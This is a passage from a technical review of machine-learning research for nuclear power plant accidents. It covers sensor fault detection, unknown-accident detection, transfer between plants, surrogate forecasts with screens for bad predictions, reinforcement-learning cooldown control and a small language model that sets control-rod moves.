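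A program has to identify a bad reading before it can replace it, which is difficult after a reactor trip because nearly all the readings change at once. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, trained a recurrent network to rate how trustworthy each instrument is during an emergency. They inserted artificial errors into the readings from accidents run on the compact nuclear simulator. In *RNN-based integrated system for real-time sensor fault detection and fault-informed accident diagnosis* (2023), they combined fault detection and accident diagnosis in one system and studied the output an operator would get as the accident developed.

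A program of this kind learns to find the errors that its developers inserted. It also has trouble telling a broken instrument from an accident missing from its training data, since both produce readings that do not fit together. At Three Mile Island, a detector trained on the vendor's simulator might well have rejected the rising pressurizer level, although the gauge was working. If the system had then substituted a falling level, it would have correctly diagnosed a LOCA despite the error. In another accident, the same mistake could remove the only reading that showed what was wrong.

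### Accidents missing from the training data

Softmax has no way to express that none of the labels fits. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery*, a 2024 study of industrial machines, points out that an ordinary classifier given a new kind of fault will name the wrong fault or, possibly worse, report that the machine is healthy. It considers three ways to make the program's uncertainty visible:

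- switching off random parts of the network and repeating the calculation, to find out whether the answer changes (dropout sampling)
- learning a range for each weight in place of a single value (a Bayesian neural network)
- training several networks separately and comparing their answers (a deep ensemble)

Large disagreement suggests that the input is unfamiliar, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is familiar, because agreement can come from shared training, as it did among the operators who had all learned the same rule from one vendor.

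Another method uses an autoencoder trained only on known accidents. It should reconstruct those well and others badly, so the program can withhold a label when the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Yang and Kim (2020) combined an autoencoder with a recurrent network in this way, and Li, Qiu and colleagues describe the result as a model that can output "I don't know". Lee, Lee and Lee mention similar work by Pinheiro and colleagues, who added a "don't know" response to an existing accident classifier, and by Nicolau and Schirru. Jeong and colleagues apply a related check to forecasts.

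The designer still has to choose how large a difference should make the program withhold a label. Suppose the program withholds a label in 95% of unknown accidents and 2% of known ones, and that known accidents are 50 times as common. In every 51 accidents, it would then withhold a label for about one known accident and one unknown one, so about half of the unlabeled accidents would be ones it could have identified. That seems acceptable, because crews with symptom-based procedures can protect the core without a diagnosis.

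The 95% is much harder to establish than the 2%. Researchers can measure it only by withholding known accidents from training, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. If they train on tube ruptures and withhold small LOCAs, the program may well reconstruct the unfamiliar accident accurately and label it "tube rupture". If they withhold a control rod fault, the difference will probably be obvious. Researchers can therefore infer little about the detection rate for one accident from the rate for another.

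We think a "don't know" answer could have been useful at Three Mile Island in 1979. An autoencoder trained on the vendor's simulator, where pressure and level fell together in every leak, would probably have reconstructed the accident's readings poorly. A warning that the plant's behavior was unfamiliar might have made the crew hesitate to cut the injection.

### Other power levels

A classifier trained only on runs that start at full power may well mistake normal operation at half power for an accident. In a typical pressurised water reactor at full power, the water leaves the core about 35°C hotter than it entered. At half power and the same flow, the difference is about 17°C. In the runs used for training, a difference that small appears only after something has gone wrong and the power has fallen.

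Both Fang and colleagues and Lee, Lee and Lee trained and tested only on runs that start at full power, so their scores don't measure performance at other power levels. Fang and colleagues leave other power levels and unknown faults to future work. Lee, Lee and Lee say that further simulations could add start-up and shutdown. Yang and Kim designed their program for periods when the operators are raising the reactor's power, and it is one of the few that address both other power levels and unknown faults.

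This problem is easier to fix than others in this field, because developers know that plants run at part power and simulators can start there. A reactor that is already shut down is harder to cover because it has so little in common with the runs that developers usually simulate.

### Moving a program to a different plant

A program trained on a simulator has to work on a plant that behaves differently. Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, imitated this step by training on one simulated plant and testing on two others. They used the RELAP5 system code for all three:

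- the training plant, a 3,600-megawatt reactor with four loops that had run at only 2,400 megawatts in its first year
- a similar plant that had run at full power in its first year and had faster pumps
- a 50-megawatt reactor with two loops

The program receives 15 simulated sensor readings, along with the power demand and the reactor's output, and classifies the plant only as normal or faulty. The breaks are very small, between 0.02% and 0.2% of the pipe's area in the large plants and between 0.1% and 1% in the small one. The simulations also vary the power by up to 10% and shift the control system's thresholds, so normal operation is not perfectly steady.

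| Program | Training plant | Similar plant | Small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Same network with domain adaptation | – | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| Network that combines sensors early, with adaptation | 94.0% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| The same with a recurrent layer and more connections | 93.2% | 91.3% | 89.6% |

A different operating history and faster pumps alone lowered the ordinary program's score by 15 percentage points. On the small reactor, it recognised almost no normal operation as normal, and it missed some breaks of every size in the reactor's circuit. A crew would probably have switched it off because of the false alarms.

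Domain adaptation means adjusting a program to a new setting without labelled examples from that setting. Wood and colleagues gave the program labelled runs from the training plant, both normal and faulty, and unlabelled normal runs from the new plant. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the readings into a set of features, and a classifier works from those. Training minimises:

total loss = classification error on the training plant + difference between the two plants' features − information the features share

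The second term is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of the two plants after a transformation that also makes the averages sensitive to the spread and shape of the data. When this term is small, the new plant's features resemble those the classifier learned from. The third term discourages the encoder from discarding useful information to produce this resemblance.

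Data from normal operation can correct for some differences between plants. Suppose the training plant runs at 155 bar, a certain leak lowers its pressure to 150, and the program learns to report a leak below about 152 bar. At a second plant that normally runs at 150 bar, the program would raise false alarms all day. Adaptation can use recordings of the second plant's normal operation to lower the limit. Utilities already have plenty of such recordings.

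But the same leak might lower the pressure at the second plant by only one bar, or raise a water level that fell at the first. Recordings of normal operation would not show this. Adaptation corrects for differences in how two plants run, but it relies on faults changing them in similar ways. A program could not have learned from normal data at Three Mile Island how the pressurizer behaves when a relief valve sticks open.

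Another problem with matching plants this way is that the training plant's data include faults, while the new plant's data do not. If the two sets of features matched perfectly, some of the new plant's normal operation would have to look like a fault. The results suggest that this did little harm here, since the best programs lost only about four percentage points on the small reactor.

The overall accuracies also don't show how poorly the networks detected simulated breaks at the outlet of a steam generator, outside the reactor's own circuit. Two of the three networks detected none of these breaks even at the training plant, and the third detected only a few. Wood and colleagues suggest that the program had too few examples, or that the model of that part of the plant was less detailed. They warn against relying on their methods as general anomaly detectors.

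All three plants share one physics code, so the experiment does not test errors in the code. Nobody could have calculated the 45.6% or the 89.9% at a real plant, because both figures require labelled accidents there. An operator could measure how often the adapted program raised false alarms, but would have little evidence that it could detect a break.

*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* uses a prototypical network, which converts each accident to a point in an abstract space and averages the points for each type to get a prototype. A new accident receives the label of the nearest prototype. Meta-learning means training a program to learn new tasks from a few examples, and here the aim is to capture the symptoms of an accident without depending on exact values. The paper reports that the program, trained on one simulator, properly diagnosed the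 accidents on a simulator of a different type of plant.

These experiments rest on the assumption that symptoms are almost identical in the simulator and the plant, even where the values differ. This is reasonable for accidents that engineers understand well, such as tube ruptures. The assumption fails when the simulator has a symptom wrong, as the Babcock & Wilcox simulator did. Comparing two simulators would not reveal the error if both were built on the same misunderstanding.

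### Tests on real reactors

Very few published tests use readings from a real reactor, and none that we know of comes close to showing that a trained classifier can diagnose a real accident. Utilities may have run other tests privately.

Two of the studies use the small research reactor at Purdue University, the source of the PURSE recordings. In *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, researchers in 2025 staged eight events on the running reactor, giving their program 14 conditions to distinguish. The events represented cyberattacks and other disturbances, not accidents, and the researchers write that widespread use of such technology in nuclear plants is still years away. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* uses the reactor's recordings to find which sensors are giving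 wrong readings and for how long. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) looks for anomalies in measurements of neutron distribution in South Africa's SAFARI-1 research reactor.

These experiments include the noise and irregularities that simulators leave out, and the first also shows that a program can keep up with a reactor in real time. But a failure in a research reactor's data system is very different from a loss of coolant, and a research reactor produces much less decay heat than a power plant.

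One test did use data from a power station. Lee, Lee and Lee report that Galbally and Galbally classified nine kinds of transient at the Cofrentes plant in Spain, using seven plant readings and other conditions from its operating record. Their method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses one series of readings in time to see how well it fits another, so it suits events that follow the same course at different speeds. The nine kinds include a reduction to zero power and the flooding of the vessel during a shutdown, which are much closer to routine operation than to an emergency. The test still provides evidence, which no simulated test can, that a program can recognise patterns in the records of a working plant.

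The closest thing to a test on a real accident is Cilliers's *Benchmarking an expert fault detection and diagnostic system* (2013). In earlier work, Cilliers had combined fault signals from separate plant systems to determine the location and size of a fault. The 2013 paper applies those techniques to the sequence of events at Three Mile Island to examine whether better information could have given the operators a clearer idea of the plant's condition. Because Cilliers used an expert system, the results are only indirect evidence about programs that learn from examples. It is unclear from the summary whether the system worked from the readings recorded in 1979 or from a simulation of them. Cilliers also chose an accident that investigators had explained more than thirty years earlier.

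## Experiments in forecasting how an accident develops

People managing an accident need to know how much time they have and what each action would do. Researchers have trained surrogate models to forecast both quickly. On simulated accidents of the type the models were trained on, most forecasts are good and a few are badly wrong. Researchers have recently tried to identify the bad ones before anyone relies on them.

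### Why responders want forecasts

Most actions available to a technical support centre can do harm as well as good. For example, cold water can cool an overheated core, but it also makes steam, which raises the pressure and can react with hot metal to form hydrogen.

*Development of COmputerized Severe Accident Information AID for NPP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a support system called COSAIN for South Korean emergency teams. One of its functions forecasts the main plant readings up to two hours ahead. Another lets staff select a pump and see the predicted effects before starting it, with readings that would show success grouped separately from those that would show side effects. COSAIN is still a design, and its developers leave a working prototype and trials with users to future work.

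Physics codes can make the same forecasts, but Bae, Song and Kim (2025), in *Application and Limitations of Deep Learning for Predicting Severe Accident Progression*, consider them too slow for decisions during an accident. If a support centre wanted to compare six options over the next two hours and needed the results in ten minutes, one computer would have to simulate 12 hours in 10 minutes, or 72 times real time. The ASSAS project's simulator only has to keep up with real time, but even that requires the ASTEC code to run more than four times faster, according to ASSAS's *AI for nuclear*.

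By April 2024 the project had cut ASTEC's run time to a third without surrogates, according to CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence for the Simulation of Severe AccidentS*, a progress report in the EU's research database. Surrogates could provide the rest. If a surrogate replaces one part of the code, the gain depends on how much of the run time that part used:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of run time replaced)

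A fourfold speedup therefore requires replacing parts of the code that take up at least 75% of the running time. A surrogate for the whole code can be thousands of times faster, but then no physics equations constrain the forecast. ASSAS also describes a more cautious option, where a learned model only supplies the first guess for the code's equation solver. The solver still has to satisfy the equations, so a bad guess should slow the calculation without making it less accurate.

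### How small errors grow

The most thorough recent test of a whole-code surrogate is Jeong and colleagues' ABC-Transformer, which imitates the MAAP code for one family of accidents at the OPR1000. In its main version each step covers 15 minutes. The input is the last ten states of the plant. Each state consists of ten readings (pressures, temperatures and water levels) and ten on-off values for equipment and crew actions. The output is the ten readings 15 minutes later. To look further ahead, the program drops the oldest state, adds its own prediction and repeats the calculation:

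readings at 2.5 h = f(states from 0 to 2.25 h)

readings at 2.75 h = f(states from 0.25 to 2.25 h, predicted state at 2.5 h)

After ten steps, every reading in the input is itself a prediction. The program needs 279 steps to reach 72 hours.

*Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the general weakness of this method, which is that small errors accumulate and amplify. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the amplification. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.1% of a reading's range, always in the same direction, and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor a:

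error after n steps = 0.1% × (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

If a is 0.9, old errors fade and the total levels off at 1%. If a is 1, they add up to 28% after 279 steps. If a is 1.01, the formula gives 150%, so the forecast becomes useless well before the end. Accidents probably involve both errors that fade and errors that grow. A control system that holds a water level steady tends to cancel errors in the forecast level, while an overheating core reacts with steam and heats itself further, so a small error in temperature can grow.

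The program also causes a distribution shift when it uses its own predictions as input. If it trained only on correct past readings, these slightly wrong predictions are unlike anything in the training data. Jeong and colleagues reduced this problem with scheduled sampling, in which training sometimes replaces the latest correct readings with the program's own prediction. The chance of a replacement starts at zero and rises to 50%. The share of forecasts that failed fell from 9.7% to 3.2%, but the two versions also differed in other training settings, which may explain part of the improvement. Even in the better version, the average error grew from 0.16% of a reading's range at the first step to 8.3% at the last.

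Shorter steps make each prediction easier but increase the number of steps. With conventional training, the average error of a single prediction fell from 0.70% to 0.22% of the range when the step shrank from an hour to five minutes. The full 72-hour forecasts got worse:

| Step | States in 72 hours | Median R² | Forecasts with R² below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 73 | 0.963 | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 145 | 0.967 | 1.9% |
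| 15 minutes | 289 | 0.938 | 3.2% |
| 5 minutes | 865 | 0.919 | 5.8% |

The five-minute version would have been the best choice based on single-step accuracy alone. Jeong and colleagues chose 15-minute steps as a compromise, because hourly steps can miss fast changes such as the uncovering of the core.

### How good the 72-hour forecasts are

The 1,100 test accidents were whole runs that the program had not trained on, which avoids the leakage that makes many diagnostic scores hard to interpret. The researchers calculated R² separately for each accident, pooling the ten readings and measuring deviations from each reading's mean in that accident. The median R² was 0.938, so in the median accident the squared errors came to 6.2% of the squared deviations, and the typical error was about a quarter of the typical deviation (√0.062 ≈ 0.25). That is accurate enough to follow the general course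 of an accident, but errors at particular moments could still be large.

In 35 of the 1,100 accidents (3.2%), R² was below zero, so a constant value for each reading would have been more accurate. The comparison is a little harsh, because nobody could know the right constants until the accident was over. But a constant is useless as a forecast of an accident, so a program that does worse has failed. These failures lower the mean R² to 0.836. Three more versions, trained the same way from different random starting points, failed on 53, 30 and 51 of the same 1,100 accidents.

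The program did worst on the readings that matter most for decisions. In the conventionally trained version, the median R² was 0.90 for all ten readings but 0.61 for those that severe accident guidelines depend on. The program also under-predicted escalating readings at most steps of the forecast. One likely reason is that training penalises squared errors. When the timing of a temperature jump is uncertain, a prediction between the low and high values minimises the expected penalty. For a support centre, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate of the same size, because it suggests that there is more time to act than there is.

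### A timetable from the code it replaces

The surrogate's ten on-off inputs cover seven kinds of safety equipment, such as injection pumps and containment sprays, and three severe-accident measures, such as lowering the reactor's pressure. Jeong and colleagues took the timing of all ten from MAAP's record of each accident and gave the surrogate the correct values throughout the 72 hours.

Some of that information would be available in a real emergency. A support centre can enter the actions it is considering, as COSAIN's users would. But nobody knows when a working pump will fail. Automatic starts are also a problem. A containment spray, for example, starts when the pressure reaches a set limit, and MAAP had to calculate the pressure to determine when that happened. The surrogate therefore received information about the future from the code it is supposed to replace. Developers could let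 the surrogate start the spray when its own predicted pressure reaches the limit, but then an error in the predicted pressure would also make the spray start at the wrong time.

To test how much the timetable mattered, the researchers took the conventionally trained version and held its on-off inputs at their initial values for the whole forecast. Its median R² fell from 0.899 to −4.68, which means the squared errors were 5.68 times those of a constant forecast equal to the mean. The test is extreme because the inputs indicate that no equipment will start or stop for three days. The program was therefore forecasting a different accident from the one that happened, so the low score doesn't show that it learned the physics badly. The result does show that the 0.938 measures how well the program forecasts when the timetable is already known. We would expect a score between these extremes if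 a crew supplied its planned actions and had to guess the rest, but the study did not test this.

### A screen for bad forecasts

Because a few forecasts fail badly, it would help to know which ones. Jeong and colleagues screen them with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is compared with the training data:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the list of ten readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which ones move together. Suppose pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The distance is 1.03 when both are one standard deviation above average, but 4.47 when pressure is one standard deviation above and temperature is one below. Neither reading is unusual on its own in either case, but the second combination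 is rare.

The screen works as follows:

1. Calculate μ and Σ from the 9,900 development runs, which contain about 2.9 million states.
2. Run the surrogate to 72 hours, calculate D for every predicted state, and take the average.
3. Do this for 550 of the 1,100 test accidents, and set the threshold at the value that 40% of them fall below. In the reference version this was 2.25.
4. Apply the threshold to the other 550. Accept the forecast if its average distance is below the threshold. Otherwise, discard it and run MAAP.

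The averages come from the surrogate's own forecast, so the screen can run without a MAAP result for comparison. In the reference version, it accepted 202 of the 550 forecasts, or 37%. All 18 forecasts with an R² below zero were among the 348 sent to MAAP. A random selection of 202 forecasts would have had less than a one in 4,000 chance of avoiding all 18 failures, so the distance is clearly related to failure. The screen also accepted no such failures in the other three versions.

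With zero failures in 202 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result may also look better than it should because the researchers chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same accidents. Two looser rules let through between five and eight failures in each version. Jeong and colleagues say the whole procedure should be frozen and tested on newly generated accidents.

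The screen was much worse at catching errors in the temperature of the steam or water leaving the core, which crews use to judge whether the core is being cooled. A forecast violated the researchers' temperature criteria if its peak was wrong by more than 100°C, if it reached 1,204°C more than an hour too early or too late, or if it reached that temperature when the MAAP run did not, or vice versa. Across the four versions, an average of 8.8% of accepted forecasts violated at least one criterion. In the reference version, 26 of 202 accepted forecasts (13%) did so, compared with 21% of forecasts without screening. No accepted forecast missed a rise to 1,204°C.

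The difference also shows up in the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the screen gives a randomly chosen bad forecast a larger distance than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The screen scored 0.895 at identifying forecasts with R² below zero and 0.579 at identifying temperature violations. An overall score can miss a brief temperature error because it pools ten readings over nearly three days. Conversely, the forecast with the lowest R², −1.8, missed the peak temperature by only 39°C.

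Jeong and colleagues also report that the combined workflow, in which MAAP runs replace the discarded forecasts, got the peak temperature right to within 100°C in 97% of cases. This figure overstates the accuracy of the forecasts, because 63% of the cases were MAAP runs, which are correct by definition when MAAP is the reference.

The researchers say the surrogate is "not a real-time decision-support tool". They recommend it for work in advance, such as sorting through many possible accidents and comparing strategies before writing guidelines. We agree, and the screen suits that work well. An analyst with 10,000 accidents to study could accept about 3,700 surrogate forecasts and run MAAP for the rest. The researchers did not measure MAAP's run time, so we don't know how much time this would save.

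Falling back on MAAP is less attractive in an emergency. In most cases the support centre would have no usable forecast until MAAP had finished running, and this would probably happen more often in an unusual accident. MAAP would also need a description of the accident, including what had failed and when, which the centre might still be trying to work out. The resulting forecast would contain MAAP's errors, including those behind its disagreements with MELCOR about damaged cores.

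### Two-hour forecasts

Shorter forecasts avoid much of the accumulated error. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Action-based prediction for Nuclear Power Plants at Severe Accident*, developed the model that COSAIN uses to predict the effects of an action. They trained and tested it on 11,673 MAAP runs of a large pipe break at the APR1400 in which all the safety injection pumps fail. The model takes 35 readings and the state of three sets of pumps, and forecasts 18 quantities over the next two hours. On 2,335 runs kept out of training, R² was 0.987 and the average error was 2.5% of the true value.

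This does not make it a better model than the ABC-Transformer, because its horizon is about one thirty-fifth as long and the accident is different. The study also gives an example of leakage. The average error was 1.3% on validation data drawn at random from the training runs, about half the error on separate runs.

Kim and colleagues also properly tested new break sizes, but only ones between the sizes used in training. They simulated breaks from 6 to 30 inches at intervals of a tenth of an inch, trained networks on coarser subsets, and measured the error on the full set. With training breaks one inch apart, the error was 2.9%. This is good evidence that the surrogate can handle a 10.4-inch break after training on 10 and 11 inches. The test provides no evidence about a 4-inch break, which would drain the reactor more slowly and leave it at high pressure for longer.

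A single forecast also doesn't show how far the outcome might differ from it. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Nuclear Power Plant Transients via TimeGrad-inspired Diffusion Modeling*, Lee, Cho and Seo (2026) tried to estimate this uncertainty with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible forecast remains. Repeating this with new noise produces a range of forecasts. They trained the model on 2,000 simulated large pipe breaks and tested it on 500 others. It uses data from the first 20 minutes of an accident to predict containment pressure, hydrogen concentration and the reactor's water level for the next two hours.

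The central forecasts were accurate, but the ranges were too narrow. A band designed to contain 80% of outcomes contained only 65%. The researchers acknowledge this and call the model an initial benchmark. Developers can widen the band until it contains 80% of simulated outcomes, but that would correct it only for accidents like the simulated ones and would still not account for any error in MAAP.

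### Forecasting another type of accident

Jeong and colleagues do not claim that their surrogate works for other accidents, plants or codes, and the ASSAS team expects its surrogates to be specific to the design and scenarios they were trained on. The distance screen might give a warning when an accident is of a new type, if the accident leads to forecasts with unusual combinations of readings, but we see several ways it could fail.

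The most serious problem is that the screen checks the surrogate's predictions and not the plant. A surrogate learns to produce states like those in its training data, so in an unfamiliar accident it may drift back towards a familiar one and predict an ordinary course that is wrong. The distance would then be small. For example, a surrogate trained on the simulator used before Three Mile Island could have predicted that pressure and water level would fall together, and the screen would have accepted the forecast.

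The distance also ignores the ten on-off inputs, so an unusual combination of failed equipment raises it only if the predicted readings become unusual too. Averaging can also hide a short rise in the distance. If the distance is 2.0 for most of the forecast but 7.0 for three hours, the average is 2.2, just below the threshold. Three hours can easily include the whole period in which the core overheats.

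Building physical laws into the program might help more, because the conservation of mass and energy holds in every accident. Bae and colleagues describe physics-informed neural networks, which add a penalty during training whenever the output violates a known equation:

total loss = a × (mismatch with data) + b × (violation of the equations) + c × (violation of the starting and boundary conditions)

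The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. The example problem is heat flowing into a thick slab, which involves one equation and one material. A severe accident involves boiling, melting and chemical reactions in many connected parts of the plant, and Bae and colleagues list scaling up to such problems as an unsolved difficulty. The penalty discourages violations of the equations but doesn't rule them out, so a program could still violate them when forecasting an accident far from its training data.

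One advantage of a forecast over a diagnosis in an emergency is that the crew can soon check it against the plant's readings. If a program predicts at noon that the pressure will be 80 bar at one o'clock and it is actually 110, the crew have reason to distrust its forecast for two o'clock. They can also restart the forecast from current readings, which removes the accumulated error. This check could expose an unfamiliar accident that the distance screen had missed, but only after the accident had visibly departed from the forecast. It also requires working instruments, and Jeong and colleagues point out that the quantities their surrogate predicts may not be available from the plant once the core is badly damaged.

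## Experiments in choosing and carrying out actions

A surrogate model can forecast what an action would do. Researchers have also trained programs to choose the action, and in simulators some of them can cool down a reactor after an accident or change its power quite precisely. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, usually the one the program trained in. The few trials on real machines did not involve a reactor emergency.

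### Trial and error in a simulated plant

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The program receives the state of the plant, a list of readings such as pressures, temperatures and water levels. It chooses an action, such as opening a valve by 30%, and the simulator calculates the next state. A formula written by the designers turns the result into a reward. The episode ends when the plant reaches its goal, breaks a limit or runs out of time, and the simulator starts again. Over many episodes the program adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as it can.

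Designers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The discount factor and the time between decisions determine how far ahead the program plans. With a factor of 0.99 and a decision every second, a reward ten minutes away keeps only 0.2% of its value (0.99⁶⁰⁰), so the program would learn to ignore a tank that runs dry in an hour. With a decision every minute, a reward an hour away keeps 55%.

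The mathematics also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. This holds in a simulator if the program receives everything the simulator uses, but not in a control room, where the readings may leave out important facts. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light for the relief valve didn't show whether the valve had actually closed.

A program can't learn this way in a real plant, because many of its attempts would be disastrous. Operators could perhaps let a trained program keep learning within tight limits during normal operation, but it would hardly ever encounter an accident.

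Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments below use a method called soft actor-critic. It trains two kinds of network together: a critic, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and an actor, which chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Bae, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, give the rule behind the critic's estimate, which in words is:

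value of an action = reward now + γ × average of [value of next action − α × log(probability of next action)]

Here γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of a bonus for unpredictability. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the program earns more of the bonus by varying its choices. It keeps trying two valve positions while they look about equally good, and settles on one when that position's extra reward outweighs the bonus.

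Bae, Kim and Lee applied the method to a routine task, heating a reactor's cooling water during start-up. Their program adjusts four valves and the pressurizer's heater to bring pressure and water volume to chosen values. It earns a reward only when it succeeds, so the designers don't have to weigh one goal against the other, but the program has little to learn from at first. The researchers therefore added hindsight replay. If the program aimed for 30 bar and reached 20, the training software also stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach 20.

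In a hands-on test, the trained program also cooled the plant down with substantial success, although it had only practised heating. This is encouraging, but the test used the same simulator and the same five devices, with no faults. It therefore does not show how the program would perform in an accident, when the plant may behave in ways not encountered in training, even if the goal is familiar.

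Designers can also restrict a program's experience without meaning to. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers* (2022) describes a program that holds the pressure between 25 and 29 kilograms per square centimetre during another part of start-up. Training stops whenever the pressure leaves this range. This saves time, but the program never practises bringing the pressure back into range, which it would have to do after a serious disturbance.

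### Cooling down a leaking reactor

In 2021, South Korean researchers reported a soft actor-critic program for emergency operation. It learned to lower the pressure and temperature of the reactor's circuit along prescribed curves without cooling it too fast, and it met these constraints in a test on the compact nuclear simulator.

*Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control* (Seoung, Bae and Lee, 2025) covers a more specific emergency, a small LOCA in which safety injection has failed. The crew then have to lower the pressure in the reactor's circuit until low-pressure pumps can inject water. They release steam from the steam generators to the atmosphere, which draws heat out of the circuit, and refill the generators with auxiliary feedwater pumps. The low-pressure system can take over at about 177°C and 285 pounds per square inch.

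The circuit must not cool faster than 55.6°C an hour, because the thermal stress could damage the reactor vessel, the steam generators or the pipes. From 290°C, a typical temperature soon after a trip, the cooldown therefore takes at least two hours. The reactor loses water the whole time, so cooling too slowly is also dangerous.

Seoung and colleagues trained the program with four different rewards and tested each version ten times. In the table, d is the difference between the actual cooling rate and 55.6°C an hour. The overshoot ratio measures how often the program exceeded the limit. The mean squared error measures how closely it tracked 55.6°C an hour. The last column gives the increase in that error when the researchers added noise to the auxiliary feedwater flow signal.

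| Reward | Overshoot ratio | Mean squared error | Increase with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 1,000 × (1 − d/5), above or below the limit | 61.5% | 9.51 | 1.5% |
| 2: the same, but zero above the limit | 10.9% | 8.76 | 1.9% |
| 3: 1,000 × (1 − d/5)³, but zero above the limit | 17.5% | 4.25 | 1.4% |
| 4: 1,000 if d is below 0.05, otherwise zero | 19.2% | 10.16 | 2.3% |

Rewards 1 to 3 are also zero when d is 5 or more.

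Seoung and colleagues consider reward 3 the most balanced. It gave the best tracking, with a typical error of about 2.1°C an hour (√4.25), compared with 3.0 for reward 2. But the program trained with it broke the safety limit 60% more often than the one trained with reward 2.

The formulas suggest why. Suppose the cooling rate usually comes out as the program intends, but is 1°C an hour too high 30% of the time. The program can aim at the limit or 1°C an hour below it:

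| | Aim at the limit | Aim 1°C an hour below |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 2 | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.7 × 800 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 860 |
| Reward 3 | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.7 × 512 + 0.3 × 1,000 ≈ 658 |

With reward 2, the program scores higher by keeping a margin below the limit, and it never breaks the limit. With reward 3, it scores higher by running at the limit, which it breaks 30% of the time. Reward 3 falls so steeply below the limit that a small margin loses more reward than the occasional overshoot.

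A more basic problem is that all four rewards use the limit itself as the target, so even a very accurate program will exceed it whenever something fluctuates. A target of 50°C an hour would leave a margin of 5.6°C an hour, more than twice the typical error under reward 3, and would add about 14 minutes to a cooldown from 290°C. Before training, the designers would have to judge whether the margin is worth 14 more minutes of leakage at the plant.

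The rewards also have no term for the water level in the core, which the cooldown is meant to protect. Rewards 2 and 3 give zero both for exceeding the limit and for cooling far too slowly, so a program that is already well below the target loses nothing by overshooting. The overshoot ratio counts an excess of 0.1°C an hour the same as an excess of 10°C an hour, although the larger one is much worse for the vessel.

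The noise made little difference, changing the typical error by less than 0.04°C an hour. But it affected only one signal, and the study doesn't report how large the noise was or whether it caused more overshoots. A flow meter stuck at a plausible value would be a more informative test than random noise. Only one program seems to have been trained for each reward. Programs trained the same way from different random starts can behave quite differently, so the gap between 10.9% and 17.5% may be partly due to chance.

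### A language model that moves control rods

The small language model that Lee and colleagues trained on the KOMODO simulator has 360 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It receives a starting power and a target power and writes out six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods. The researchers ran its commands in the simulator 2,000 times for each size of training set:

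| Training examples | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

This large improvement is the most direct evidence in this field that more simulated examples can make a controller better at the simulated task.

That task is narrow, though. The model issues one command, the simulator runs to the end, and the researchers check the final power. Lee and colleagues use "closed-loop" to mean that a simulator carries out the command. The model gets no readings during the run and can't correct itself. Responding to an emergency mostly involves making corrections. The simple formulas that Lee and colleagues used for comparison also issued only one command. The better formula, with six settings for different sizes and directions of power change, came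 within 5% in 75.8% of runs. They have not yet compared the model with the more advanced controllers that engineers would use.

The paper's abstract reports that the model concentrates 95% of its commands on "a single-bank strategy", but other passages give the figure as 76%. The detailed results explain most of the difference. The version trained on 100,000 examples moved only bank 2 in 76.1% of runs and only bank 1 in another 20%, so it moved a single bank in 96.1%. That share averages 94.9% across the three training sizes, which may be the source of the 95%. The preference for one particular bank is therefore 76%, compared with about 30% in the training data.

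Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model choosing reliable strategies and using two-bank moves only in the rare cases that need them, but the failures fit this poorly. The model moved both banks at once in 75 runs and came within 5% of the target in only 23. The other 52 runs make up all but one of its 53 failures. All the failures were on power changes smaller than 10%, where it usually succeeded by other means. These changes are also easy to score well on, because a program that never moved the rods would end within 5% of about half the targets if they were spread evenly.

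In a further experiment, the researchers trained a version of the model on 100,000 examples divided between two starting positions of the rods, and accuracy fell. From the original position, 67.3% of runs ended within 1% of the target, down from 92.0%. From the new position, 58.4% did, about 36 of 2,000 runs missed by more than 10%, and the worst missed by 21%. The large errors that had disappeared came back with the addition of just one starting position, and a damaged plant could start from any of a huge number of conditions.

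Lee and colleagues say that their results do not establish safety. They leave out abnormal operation, sensor faults and any estimate of uncertainty, so an operator couldn't tell how uncertain a command was. They suggest that for now the model should propose commands for people to check in a simulator. That seems sensible for planned power changes, when there is time to check.

### Searching for a response, or recommending one

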